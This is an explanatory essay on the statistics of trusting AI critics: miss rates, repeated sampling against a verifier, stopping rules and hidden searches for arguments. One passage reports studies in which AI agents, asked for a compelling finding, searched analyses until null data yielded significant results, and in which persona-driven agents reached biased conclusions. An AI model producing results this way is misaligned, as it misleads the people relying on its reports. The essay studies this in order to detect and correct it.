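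The user can calculate f from the ratings after setting a passing score, but not from a correlation alone. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports how often a judge gave 0.9 or more to critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or less. The open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B did so for 29% of the 58 bad critiques written by models and 10% of the 42 written by people. After training on the expert ratings, it did so for none of them. A true miss rate of about 5% could still produce zero out of 58. The 29% may overstate the miss rate in ordinary use, because other judge models had helped select the model-written critiques, and that selection favoured critiques that judges overrate.

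This approach needs experts who are usually right and who don't share the critic's mistakes. If an argument appeals to both the experts and the critic for the same bad reason, the comparison counts it as a correct pass. A critic trained on the experts' ratings is especially likely to share their mistakes.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two critics who read the same argument independently can provide an estimate of what both missed. Suppose critic A finds 12 real flaws, critic B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10 flaws, which suggests that A finds about 60% of all flaws. If its 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the total is about

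12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the critics found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain unseen. This method is called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small samples, gives (13 × 11 / 7) − 1, or about 19.4, instead of 20. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) reports that software engineers have applied the method to inspections since 1992.

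The same arithmetic can estimate f over a batch of arguments. If A correctly rejects 12 unsound arguments and B correctly rejects 10, with 6 in common, there are about 20 unsound arguments in the batch. A passed about 8 of them, so its miss rate is about 0.4.

The calculation assumes that A is no more likely to find a flaw that B found than one that B missed. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. Suppose the argument has 30 flaws, and neither critic can see 10 of them. Among the other 20, A finds 12 and B finds 10, with 6 in common, as before. The estimate is still 20 flaws with 4 missed by both critics, but they actually missed 14. Even without complete blind spots, flaws that are easy for both critics to find increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

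Litvak's planted errors show how strong this effect can be. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, each at its own average rate, a given error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping all of them. Essentially none of the 100 errors should have escaped every system, but seven did. Several of the systems came from the same developers, which probably made their blind spots more alike.

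Two runs of the same model are even less independent. In Mahmud's study, three models each judged every design five times, and a model's five verdicts all agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs. Two such runs would produce nearly identical lists of flaws, so the formula would give an estimate of almost no remaining flaws. Critics for this purpose should differ as much as possible, for example a specialist and a language model.

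False objections, by contrast, raise the estimate. If A and B each add three mistaken objections that the other doesn't make, their lists grow to 15 and 13 while the overlap stays at 6, and the estimate rises to 32.5. Counting two differently worded versions of the same objection as separate also raises the estimate, because it reduces the overlap. Someone therefore has to check and match the objections before applying the formula, and that takes expert judgment.

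Pooling the flaws that reviewers found and treating the pool as complete is riskier still. *PRISM* (2026) reports that the best AI reviewer it tested found 64% of the pooled critical flaws, against 31% for human reviews. These figures can be used to compare reviewers, but the pool omits flaws that nobody found, so both rates may overstate the share of flaws a reviewer catches.

### Whether p and f survive expert disagreement

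All of these methods rely at some point on experts to judge which arguments are sound, and experts disagree. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts such as "game" and "neighbor". Five raters, including an academic philosopher and three philosophy graduate students, judged 60 of them. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus 4.5 as judge accepted 60%. Agreement between pairs of raters was low, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.10 to 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

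A sceptic can conclude that p and f have no meaning here. If competent philosophers can't agree on which counterexamples work, there may be no fact about what share of them is valid. If so, an estimate of f measures only how far the critic's taste differs from someone else's, and more labels would make that estimate more precise without making it a miss rate.

Cooper and colleagues give some evidence against this. Four to six people independently rated 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them in meetings, under instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained, over what a text meant, how convincing an example was, and whether the position had already taken the objection into account. In one case, raters largely agreed on a critique's strength although they held opposite views about its conclusion. The outcome suggests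 that much of the disagreement in first ratings comes from oversights and different readings, which discussion can fix. The raters were a small group of colleagues, though, and others might have agreed less.

Drucker and Mahowald's raters judged separately, so their results show what happens when raters don't discuss their judgments. The paper reports acceptance and agreement rates in enough detail to calculate each rater's counts. The table treats each rater in turn as the gold standard and Opus 4.5 as the critic.

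| Gold standard | p | t | f | t / f | Precision of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Rater 2 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 2.0 | 58% |
| Rater 3 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.8 | 33% |
| Rater 4 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 1.8 | 53% |
| Rater 5 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 2.3 | 58% |

The raters disagree about how many counterexamples are valid, and precision ranges from 31% to 58% depending on the rater. But by every rater's standard, a pass from Opus 4.5 roughly doubles the odds that a counterexample is valid. Sixty items are too few to show that the ratio is this stable. Still, the sceptic seems mostly right about p, which depends heavily on the rater's standard, and less right about how much a pass should change one's mind.

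### Reporting a range

With this much uncertainty, a single figure for precision would be misleading. Suppose a critic of philosophical arguments has t = 0.9, and the base rate is 0.3. Planted flaws give f = 0.05, but a comparison with expert ratings gives 0.4. The precision of a pass is then

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 89% for the lower miss rate

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 49% for the higher one

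The user should report 49% to 89%, along with the source of each end. There is no reason to prefer the midpoint, because the two values of f come from different methods with different biases. If p could also be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, roughly the spread among Drucker and Mahowald's raters, the range becomes 36% to 92%. Even this range assumes that nobody searched through many arguments for one that supports a chosen thesis, because such a search would raise f further.

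A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Someone who needs to be 80% sure of an argument before building on it can use the formula to find the highest acceptable miss rate, f. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.9, f must be below about 0.10. The planted-flaw estimate of 0.05 meets that requirement, but if the critic misses natural flaws three times as often, as happened with Mahmud's hardware designs, f is 0.15 and precision falls to 72%.

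## Many attempts against a pass-or-fail critic

When a critic rejects an output, the generator can usually try again. If the user knows p, t and f, the attempts are independent, and any candidate that passes will do, a pass on the fiftieth attempt is as good as a pass on the first. Most people expect the later pass to be worth less, because a long search gives wrong proofs more chances to pass. A critic that misses 5% of errors will pass at least one of 50 wrong proofs 92% of the time. But a long search also gives correct proofs more chances to pass, and under the conditions above the two effects cancel exactly.

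### The success formula and its ceiling

Let a be the probability that a single attempt is correct and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all:

a = pt

s = pt + (1 − p)f

Suppose the generator keeps trying until something passes, up to n attempts. The search ends with a correct output on attempt k if the critic rejects the first k − 1 attempts and the next one is correct and passes. This has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Adding up these probabilities for k from 1 to n gives the chance S that the search ends with a correct output:

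S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n)

The first factor, a/s, is the precision of a pass and does not depend on n. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. Iyengar derives the formula for a system that makes all n attempts and then submits one of the passes at random. Submitting the first pass gives the same result, because picking a pass at random is like shuffling the attempts and taking the first pass.

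The table uses p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The last column shows how often the search would succeed if the critic never passed a wrong output.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a correct output | Ends with a wrong output | Nothing passes | Precision of a pass | Success if f were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% | 69% | 18% |
| 3 | 41% | 18% | 41% | 69% | 45% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 5% | 69% | 86% |
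| 30 | 69% | 31% | under 0.1% | 69% | over 99% |

Success cannot exceed a/s, here 69%, because more attempts don't help once every task has an attempt that passed. Wrong outputs also rise from 8% to 31% of tasks, even though precision stays the same.

With a single attempt, the critic cannot raise the number of correct outputs and may reduce it. The generator here is right 20% of the time, but the critic passes a correct output on only 18% of tasks. Iyengar found a larger loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, rejecting every patch that a judge model scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

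With few attempts, a critic that misses errors can look nearly perfect. Iyengar proves that the success rate with such a critic falls short of the last column by at most n times the average f. The shortfall becomes obvious only after more attempts, so early results are a poor guide to long searches. In a test with a simulated critic, a curve fitted to 32 attempts per problem kept rising and missed the true success rates of longer searches by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 points for the success formula.

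### Why a weak generator cannot always catch up

Interest in repeated attempts grew after *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much they can raise coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Each project's own tests decided whether an issue counted as solved. Because these tests were both the critic and the gold standard, the experiment could not reveal wrong patches that passed them.

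Where no such tests existed, the system had to pick the correct answer from its attempts, and more attempts helped much less. On competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Brown and colleagues selected answers by majority vote or score rather than by pass or fail, but they had the same problem of telling right answers from wrong ones.

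The ceiling on accuracy is lowest for weak generators. Suppose a generator solves a problem only twice in 10,000 attempts. A critic that passes 1% of wrong programs (f = 0.01) will pass about 100 of the 9,998 wrong ones along with the two correct ones, so about 2% of the passes are correct. For 90% of the passes to be correct, the critic could pass no more than about one wrong program in 45,000.

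Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model cannot match a strong model's first attempt, however many attempts it makes, if that first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's output that passes the critic. They found several such weak models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with GPT-4o as the strong model. A wrong program from a weaker model is less likely to pass the basic tests, as the measured miss rates showed, but weaker models write so many more wrong programs that a larger share of their passing programs is wrong.

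A typical wrong program, written by a model, was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded each number down to an integer. The basic tests missed this because they contained only integers. More attempts at the same problem would not have made those tests better at catching the mistake.

### What repeated rejection reveals about the task

The cancellation requires knowing p for the particular task, but users usually know only an average over many tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts at the 128 mathematics problems that Iyengar analysed. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems.

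When difficulty varies like this, each rejection makes it more likely that the task is a hard one. Suppose half the tasks are easy for the generator, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.01. The critic has t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 on both. On an easy task an attempt passes with probability 0.475, and on a hard task with probability 0.0585. After k − 1 rejections, the odds that the task is easy are therefore

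(0.525 / 0.9415)^(k − 1)

Each rejection multiplies these odds by about 0.56. The table follows the calculation through to the precision of a first pass.

| Attempt with the first pass | Chance the task is easy, before this attempt | Base rate for this attempt | Chance the passed output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.5% | 86% |
| 2 | 36% | 18.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 24% | 12.6% | 72% |
| 5 | 9% | 5.3% | 50% |
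| 10 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 19% |

The likelihood ratio t / f is 18 in every row, so the critic has not become worse. A pass is less likely to be correct because the odds were lower before it. With still more rejections, the probability that a pass is correct approaches 15%, the precision of a pass on a hard task. If the generator could not solve the hard tasks at all, it would approach zero.

By the same reasoning, sampling more attempts after a pass helps to show whether the generator can do the task, although it does not improve the first output. If the first attempt passes, it has an 86% chance of being correct. If the generator then makes nine more independent attempts at the same task and the critic rejects them all, that chance falls to 19%. The chance would be the same if the one pass had come last, because the order of independent attempts carries no information. If two of the ten attempts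 pass, each of those two has a 46% chance of being correct, and if three pass, each has an 87% chance.

The analysis above applies to new candidates. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes drawing different candidates, which is a form of search, from checking one candidate repeatedly, which it says needs a separate analysis. Near-copies of a rejected candidate add little to the chance of a pass, since the critic will probably reject them for the same reason. Ten attempts that repeat two ideas should therefore count as closer to two attempts than ten.

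A late pass can be more reliable than an early one, because f can vary between tasks too. Iyengar ran programs for 140 contest problems against their public tests and found that f was zero for most problems but high for a few. Repeated rejection can then be a sign of strict tests. Suppose every task is hard, with p = 0.01 and t = 0.9, but half have tests with f = 0.1 and half have tests that catch every error. A pass on the first attempt is correct 15% of the time. Most tasks with weak tests will have produced a pass before attempt 50, so a first pass on attempt 50 is correct 94% of the time. Whether precision falls or rises with the number of rejections therefore depends on whether task difficulty or test strictness varies more.

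### Human grading of late passes

In the one experiment where people graded early and late passes separately, late passes were worse. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem. Their critic checked only the final answer against a reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one pass and one rejection, then drew passed solutions at random from each group. Three graders with PhDs in mathematics checked 100 solutions per group without knowing which group each came from. Two judge models checked 1,000 per group.

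| Attempts needed | Wrong, by human graders | Wrong, by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong, by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, chance could explain the rise from 28% to 35% in the human graders' results, but it probably doesn't explain the rise from 28% to 49%. The judge models badly understated the error rate compared with the human graders, but the share of solutions they called wrong still roughly doubled from the first group to the last.

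A wrong solution here could still have the right final answer. In one example from the paper, a different model is asked for 1/b, where b is the decimal part of √2. Its solution gets about 2.42, turns into strings of unrelated words, and finally gives the correct 2.414. A user could accept that solution if they needed only the answer, but not if they needed a proof. The 28% is also probably too high for early passes in general, because the first group left out problems where both of the first two attempts passed, which tend to be the easiest.

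Rao and colleagues also tested the case where the critic has no correct output to pass. In data for training Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". The model produced a solution matching the false answer 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. Independent attempts, each with about a 2.2% chance of matching, would give nearly the same figures. Almost every pass on these problems is an error, so the common worry about long searches is justified for them.

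### When accepted errors have a cost

S never falls as n grows, so if a wrong output does no more harm than no output, there is no reason to stop trying. Stroebl and colleagues asked what changes when accepted errors are penalized. They took 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model and simulated searches that stopped at the first program to pass the basic tests. That program earned 1 point if it also passed the larger test suite and lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points if it failed, depending on the assumed penalty. A search that found nothing scored zero. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the programs.

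The best number of attempts was often small, even though the attempts carried no penalty of their own. When the penalty for an error was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero, meaning that the user would do better not to use the model.

The best number of attempts was finite because tasks varied in difficulty. If every task had the same p, every pass would have the same precision and the same average value. With the 69% precision in the first table, a pass is worth accepting on average if the harm from an error is less than 2.25 times the benefit of a correct output. In that case the user should keep trying indefinitely, and if the harm is greater, the user should never start. A finite number above zero is best only when early passes are worth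 accepting and later ones are not. On HumanEval, most problems were either easy or hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where a pass was more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model of this with values measured for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama solves easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, on 87% of attempts and hard ones on 13%. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. With these values, the first program to pass is correct 84% of the time if it comes on attempt one, 58% on attempt two, 42% on attempt three and 38% on attempt four. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, it is best to make none.

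The decline was sharp for Llama-3.1-70B but gradual for the Code Llama and Command families, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. A stopping point measured for one generator may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same critic and tasks.

### A rule for when to stop

These results lead to a simple rule. Let a correct accepted output be worth 1 and a wrong one cost C. Let q be the chance that the output would be correct if the next attempt passed, given all the rejections so far. If attempts are free, it is worth making another one only while

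q > C / (1 + C)

For the mixture of easy and hard tasks in the earlier example, q is 86% on the first attempt, 80.4% on the second, 50.3% on the fifth, and below 50% after that. If an error does as much harm as a correct output does good, C is 1, the threshold is 50%, and the user should stop after five attempts. If C is 4, the threshold is 80% and the limit is two attempts. If C is 9, the threshold is 90%, so the user should not accept even a first-attempt pass without another check.

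When each attempt has a cost g, the chance of a pass matters as well. Writing s for that chance, updated after each rejection, another attempt is worthwhile if

s × (q − (1 − q)C) > g

With C = 1 and g = 0.05, the limit in the same example falls from five attempts to three. If f is about the same on all tasks, the user can stop the first time the inequality fails, because each further rejection makes the next attempt less promising. If some tests are much stricter than others, a later attempt may become worthwhile again.

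Using the rule requires knowing how difficulty varies across tasks, because an average success rate would hide the hard ones. Iyengar estimates this spread from a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 attempts at each labelled task. Without a pilot, Rao and colleagues' analysis suggests a rougher method, which estimates the task's pass rate as 1/k when the first pass comes on attempt k, then subtracts the passes that errors alone would produce. With t = 1 and f = 0.05, the estimated chance that the pass is wrong is 21% on attempt five, 47% on attempt ten and 100% on attempt twenty. The last figure is too extreme, since a single pass cannot prove that the generator never succeeds. But a generator with no correct outputs would pass about once in 1/f attempts, so one pass in that many attempts is very weak evidence that the output is correct.

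A rule that ignores the harm from errors can direct effort to the wrong tasks. Iyengar tested a policy that stops work on a task at the first pass and gives the unused attempts to tasks where nothing has passed. Stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget, and reusing the savings raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average. Reallocating attempts did little harm on these contest problems, where the tests rarely passed wrong programs. With a weaker critic and tasks of varying difficulty, the policy would use the extra attempts on the tasks where a pass is least likely to be correct.

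Agreement among attempts is not a safe reason to stop either. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) gives a rule that stops once one answer is very probably the model's most common one. A model that makes the same mistake every time would quickly meet that condition.

After reaching the limit, the user can switch to another generator, but this usually helps less than one would hope because models tend to fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's data, both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved 38 of the 128 mathematics problems less than 5% of the time. Splitting the attempts between them would have raised success by 5 points if their failures had been independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

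The other option is to check late passes more carefully. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery with AI, concludes from a simplified model that the effort to check each candidate should rise as new correct results become rarer. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a pass on attempt five needs a second check with a likelihood ratio of about 6 to become as credible as a pass on attempt one, and a pass on attempt ten needs a ratio of about 27. Both figures assume that the second check's errors are independent of the first's.

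Using a stricter critic from the start also makes late passes more trustworthy. If f were 0.001 instead of 0.05 in the example, a first pass on attempt ten would be correct 92% of the time. This may partly explain why specialists upheld every proof that the strict verifier in *QED* passed, although that system's attempts were not independent.

Anyone who shares a passed output should therefore state how many attempts the critic rejected. If a recipient knows only that the generator in the example had up to ten attempts, the best estimate is the average over all first passes within that limit, which is 70%. With no limit on attempts, the average falls to 55%.

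## Many arguments for a conclusion fixed in advance

Readers often care less about an argument than about its conclusion. Someone reading a defence of free will may wonder whether the argument is sound, but mostly wants to know whether people have free will. These are separate questions, because a true thesis can have bad arguments. How much the reader should believe the thesis also depends on how the author found the argument, which the author may never mention. An author who chose the thesis first could have tried many arguments for it and shown only one that passed the critic.

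Let u be the probability that the critic passes an argument for a true thesis, and v the probability that it passes an argument for a false one. If the generator tries n independent arguments and shows one survivor, the reader learns only that at least one of the n passed. The likelihood ratio for the thesis is therefore

(1 − (1 − u)^n) / (1 − (1 − v)^n)

The table uses u = 0.30 and v = 0.05. The last column assumes that the reader started at 50%.

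| Arguments tried | At least one passes if the thesis is true | At least one passes if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance the thesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 20 | over 99% | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50 | over 99% | 92% | 1.08 | 52% |

### Why the ratio falls while the critic stays the same

Suppose the critic passes 90% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones in every row. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so a false thesis has none, and v is 0.05. If 29% of the arguments for a true thesis are sound, u is 0.29 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.05, or about 0.30.

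The ratio falls because both probabilities approach 100%, and the one for a true thesis gets close sooner. After ten attempts it is already 97%, while the one for a false thesis can still rise a lot. With enough attempts the generator will find a passing argument whether or not the thesis is true, so finding one is no evidence either way. Most of the evidence is gone once n reaches about 1/v, which is 20 here. If v were 0.001, the ratio after 50 attempts would still be about 20.

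This is compatible with a single output's precision staying constant under repeated attempts. For a true thesis, 88% of passing arguments are sound however many the generator tries, and for a false thesis none are. But the reader doesn't know whether the thesis is true, and a long search is almost as likely to find a passing argument for a false thesis as for a true one. Starting from even odds that the thesis is true, the chance that the surviving argument is sound falls from 76% with one attempt to 46% with 50.

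Showing every attempt makes the critic's verdicts evidence again. Each pass multiplies the odds on the thesis by 0.30/0.05, or 6, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. Three passes in ten attempts multiply the odds by about 25, two by 3.1, and one by 0.38, which is evidence against the thesis. The results favor the thesis only when more than about 15% of attempts pass.

When an author reports every attempt, a longer search gives better evidence. A true thesis would typically get 15 passes in 50 attempts, which would multiply the odds by about ten million. Three passes in 50 would divide them by about 8,000. Real attempts share ideas and mistakes, so the real ratios are much less extreme, but a fully reported longer search is still better evidence. Full reporting also makes the author's intentions irrelevant. If the first attempt passed and the author truthfully says so,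 the pass multiplies the odds by 6, even if the author was ready to make 49 more attempts.

### Filtered evidence

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, explains the same problem with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever the results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they report all heads and only heads, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

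A speaker with a thesis to defend might follow a different rule and name three heads whenever there are three to name. A coin that favours heads gives at least three in ten flips 99.7% of the time, and a coin that favours tails does so 70% of the time, so the ratio is only 1.4. The report is true under all three rules. Yudkowsky concludes that listeners should condition on a speaker with a particular rule having made the report, as well as on the flips.

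In *The Bottom Line*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A "clever arguer" sells his services to the owner who bids more, writes down that this owner's box has the diamond, and only then lists signs that favour it. The written conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. If an inquirer instead lists the signs of both boxes before reaching a conclusion, that conclusion depends on where the diamond is.

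The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that convincing arguments are hard to make, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources will fail to find one. Both points fit the formula. The choice of box carries no information, but finding a convincing argument for it does if the arguer could easily have failed to find one for the wrong box. *Against the Bottom Line*, another reply, points out that the process that chose the conclusion may have been a good one. If it was, the thesis has higher odds before anyone looks at the arguments, and a long hidden search for arguments barely changes those odds.

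As long as u exceeds v, the ratio for a survivor shown by this rule never drops below 1, so the reader can discount the survivor but has no reason to count it against the thesis. Yudkowsky warns against using the idea to dismiss any unwelcome argument, and notes that people who dislike an argument usually already know the best points on their own side. They have little reason to imagine that the arguer has hidden more evidence for their side.

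Courts handle the problem by hearing two biased parties. The same approach works with a generator if it makes ten attempts to argue for the thesis and ten to argue for its denial. Suppose u and v are the same for both sides. If at least one argument for the thesis survives and none for its denial does, the ratio is about 51. If at least one survives on each side, the ratio is 1, and the reader has learned that this critic will pass arguments for either view.

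### Multiple testing

Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. A significance test is a critic that passes a result when its p-value is below a threshold α, usually 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect. Here v is α, and u is the test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect. With 20 independent tests at α = 0.05 and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

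The epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this to independent teams studying one question. If R is the odds that an effect is real and β is one minus the power, the chance that it is real, given that at least one of n teams found it, is

R(1 − β^n) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n)

This is the formula for a thesis under hidden search, written as a probability. Ioannidis's example is a search for genes linked to schizophrenia, in which about one candidate in 10,000 is real and the power is 60%. One significant result raises the chance that a candidate is real to 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run the study and one finds the link, Ioannidis gives the chance as 1.5 in 10,000, but his own formula gives about 2.5. This can happen without any team hiding anything, as long as readers notice the positive result and ignore the other nine.

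Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that the model makes even large studies and meta-analyses look like modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work for any threshold. A stricter threshold makes a large difference here. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 50 tests would use 0.001 instead of 0.05. A normally distributed test with 30% power at 0.05 has only about 3% power at 0.001. But the chance that at least one of 50 such tests passes at 0.001 is 80% if the effect is real and 5% if it isn't, so the ratio of these two chances rises from 1.08 at the old threshold to about 16.

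Another remedy is to require several successes. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that replication makes a finding more likely to be true. With u = 0.30 and v = 0.05, at least three passes give a ratio of about 54 in ten attempts, but only 2.2 in 50. So a philosopher's three arguments for a thesis may be very little evidence for it if the philosopher tried many others that failed.

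AI agents can now run such searches without being asked to. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. They asked an agent running GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the regression. The agent reported a significant result in 97 of 99 trials where the programme had no effect, and in all 99 where it raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. A significant result was therefore only about 1.02 times as likely when the programme worked as when it didn't. For a single test of employment, chosen in advance, that ratio would be about 16, because the test would find a significant effect 79% of the time when the programme worked and 5% of the time when it didn't.

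Other agents searched less. On trials with no effect, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Giving an agent a point of view does not always bias its analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents with different political personas reached opposing conclusions from the same immigration data. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a significant effect that suited their persona, but none running Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. But GPT-6-Luna also reported effects in 97 of the 99 trials that had none, so a reader cannot judge how much an agent searched from how neutral it seems.

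### What silence reveals

Economists ask what a reader should infer when the author could have said more. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may end up revealing everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) applies the reasoning to firms. The firm with the best news discloses it, so investors conclude that a silent firm doesn't have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then gains by disclosing too, and so on. Economists call this unraveling, and it leads investors to treat silence as bad news.

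Suppose a reader knows that the generator made exactly ten attempts and can prove each pass. A generator with three passes will show all three, because that record gives a ratio of 25. So a reader who sees only one pass should infer nine failures and use a ratio of 0.38. The formula's value of 2.4 applies to a generator that shows one survivor no matter how many it has, as an author with room for only one argument might.

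Unraveling depends on the reader knowing how much there was to disclose. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and can then run others in private. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can run that many uninformative ones and disclose them all, which proves that nothing is hidden.

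If the receiver is unsure of the maximum, the sender may lose credibility. Suppose the public experiment leaves the receiver 50% confident, and the sender would gain if the receiver were more confident. If the sender can run another experiment, they could run a decisive test in secret and publish it only if it came out well. A receiver who sees no second test can't tell whether it came out badly or the sender had no way to run it. Dai and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, where this doubt remains even when the law requires reporting. In an audit they cite, only about 41% of 4,209 trials met the one-year deadline for submitting results.

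*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) models an expert, either honest or biased, who knows all the arguments for two options. The expert can prove any of these arguments but cannot prove that there are no others. In equilibrium, the biased expert includes some unfavourable arguments to look honest. A reader who knows which option the expert might favour should usually ignore these concessions and count only the favourable arguments, because the concessions don't show how many other unfavourable arguments the expert left out.

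In Dziuda's model, readers who know the subject do better because they know more precisely how many arguments to expect. A reader may also learn more from a less informed expert, who has seen fewer arguments, because the reader can estimate more closely how many are missing.

### When n is hidden

A reader who doesn't know n can put a probability on each possible value. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the generator was prepared to try one argument, a 30% chance that it would try ten, and a 20% chance that it would try 50. The chance of at least one pass is then

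0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.64 if the thesis is true

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.33 if it is false

The ratio is 1.9. Averaging the ratios for the three values of n gives 3.9, which is wrong because long searches produce more survivors. If the thesis started at even odds, a survivor raises the chance that the generator was prepared to make 50 attempts from 20% to 40%, and lowers the chance that it would make only one from 50% to 18%.

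A simple formula covers the case where the generator is equally likely to give up after each attempt. If m is the average number of attempts it is prepared to make, the ratio is

(u / v) × (1 + (m − 1)v) / (1 + (m − 1)u)

With u and v as before, the ratio is 2.4 for an average of ten attempts and 1.3 for an average of 50. The second figure is higher than the 1.08 for exactly 50 attempts because the generator may have planned only a short search. The ratio still tends to 1 as m grows.

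As attempts become easier to make, readers should raise their estimate of n. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a summary of their 2026 working paper on the blog dyb, Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres write that "every evidence norm is secretly a cost norm". A table of robustness checks used to be good evidence partly because trying hundreds of versions was impractical. They argue that journals should have researchers commit to the whole search space in advance and then audit the record of the search. *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* adds that requirements should grow with the capacity to search, but that this result assumes a journal that can commit to its rules and a reasonably limited set of hypotheses and tests.

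If the generator is a program, the reader can sometimes measure the effect of the search instead of guessing n. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on random subsets of the data and recorded how often it chose its original analysis again. It chose that analysis on 10% of the subsets where the analysis looked at least as significant as in the original data, but on only 0.3% of the others. They used this difference to correct the p-value. With 240 reruns per dataset, the corrected test found an effect in 2 of the 99 trials with no real effect and in 49 of the 99 with the smaller real effect. Two false findings are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but it is clearly far above 1.02.

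The agent's corrections for multiple testing did not solve the problem. The agent chose which analyses to correct for after seeing the data, so their number understated how much it had searched.

### Does it matter how someone found a valid argument?

One can object that a valid argument is valid however its author found it. A mathematician who finds a correct proof after 49 failed ones has still proved the theorem. The formula gives the same result when v is zero. If no argument for a false thesis could pass the critic, an argument that passes establishes its thesis regardless of how many were tried.

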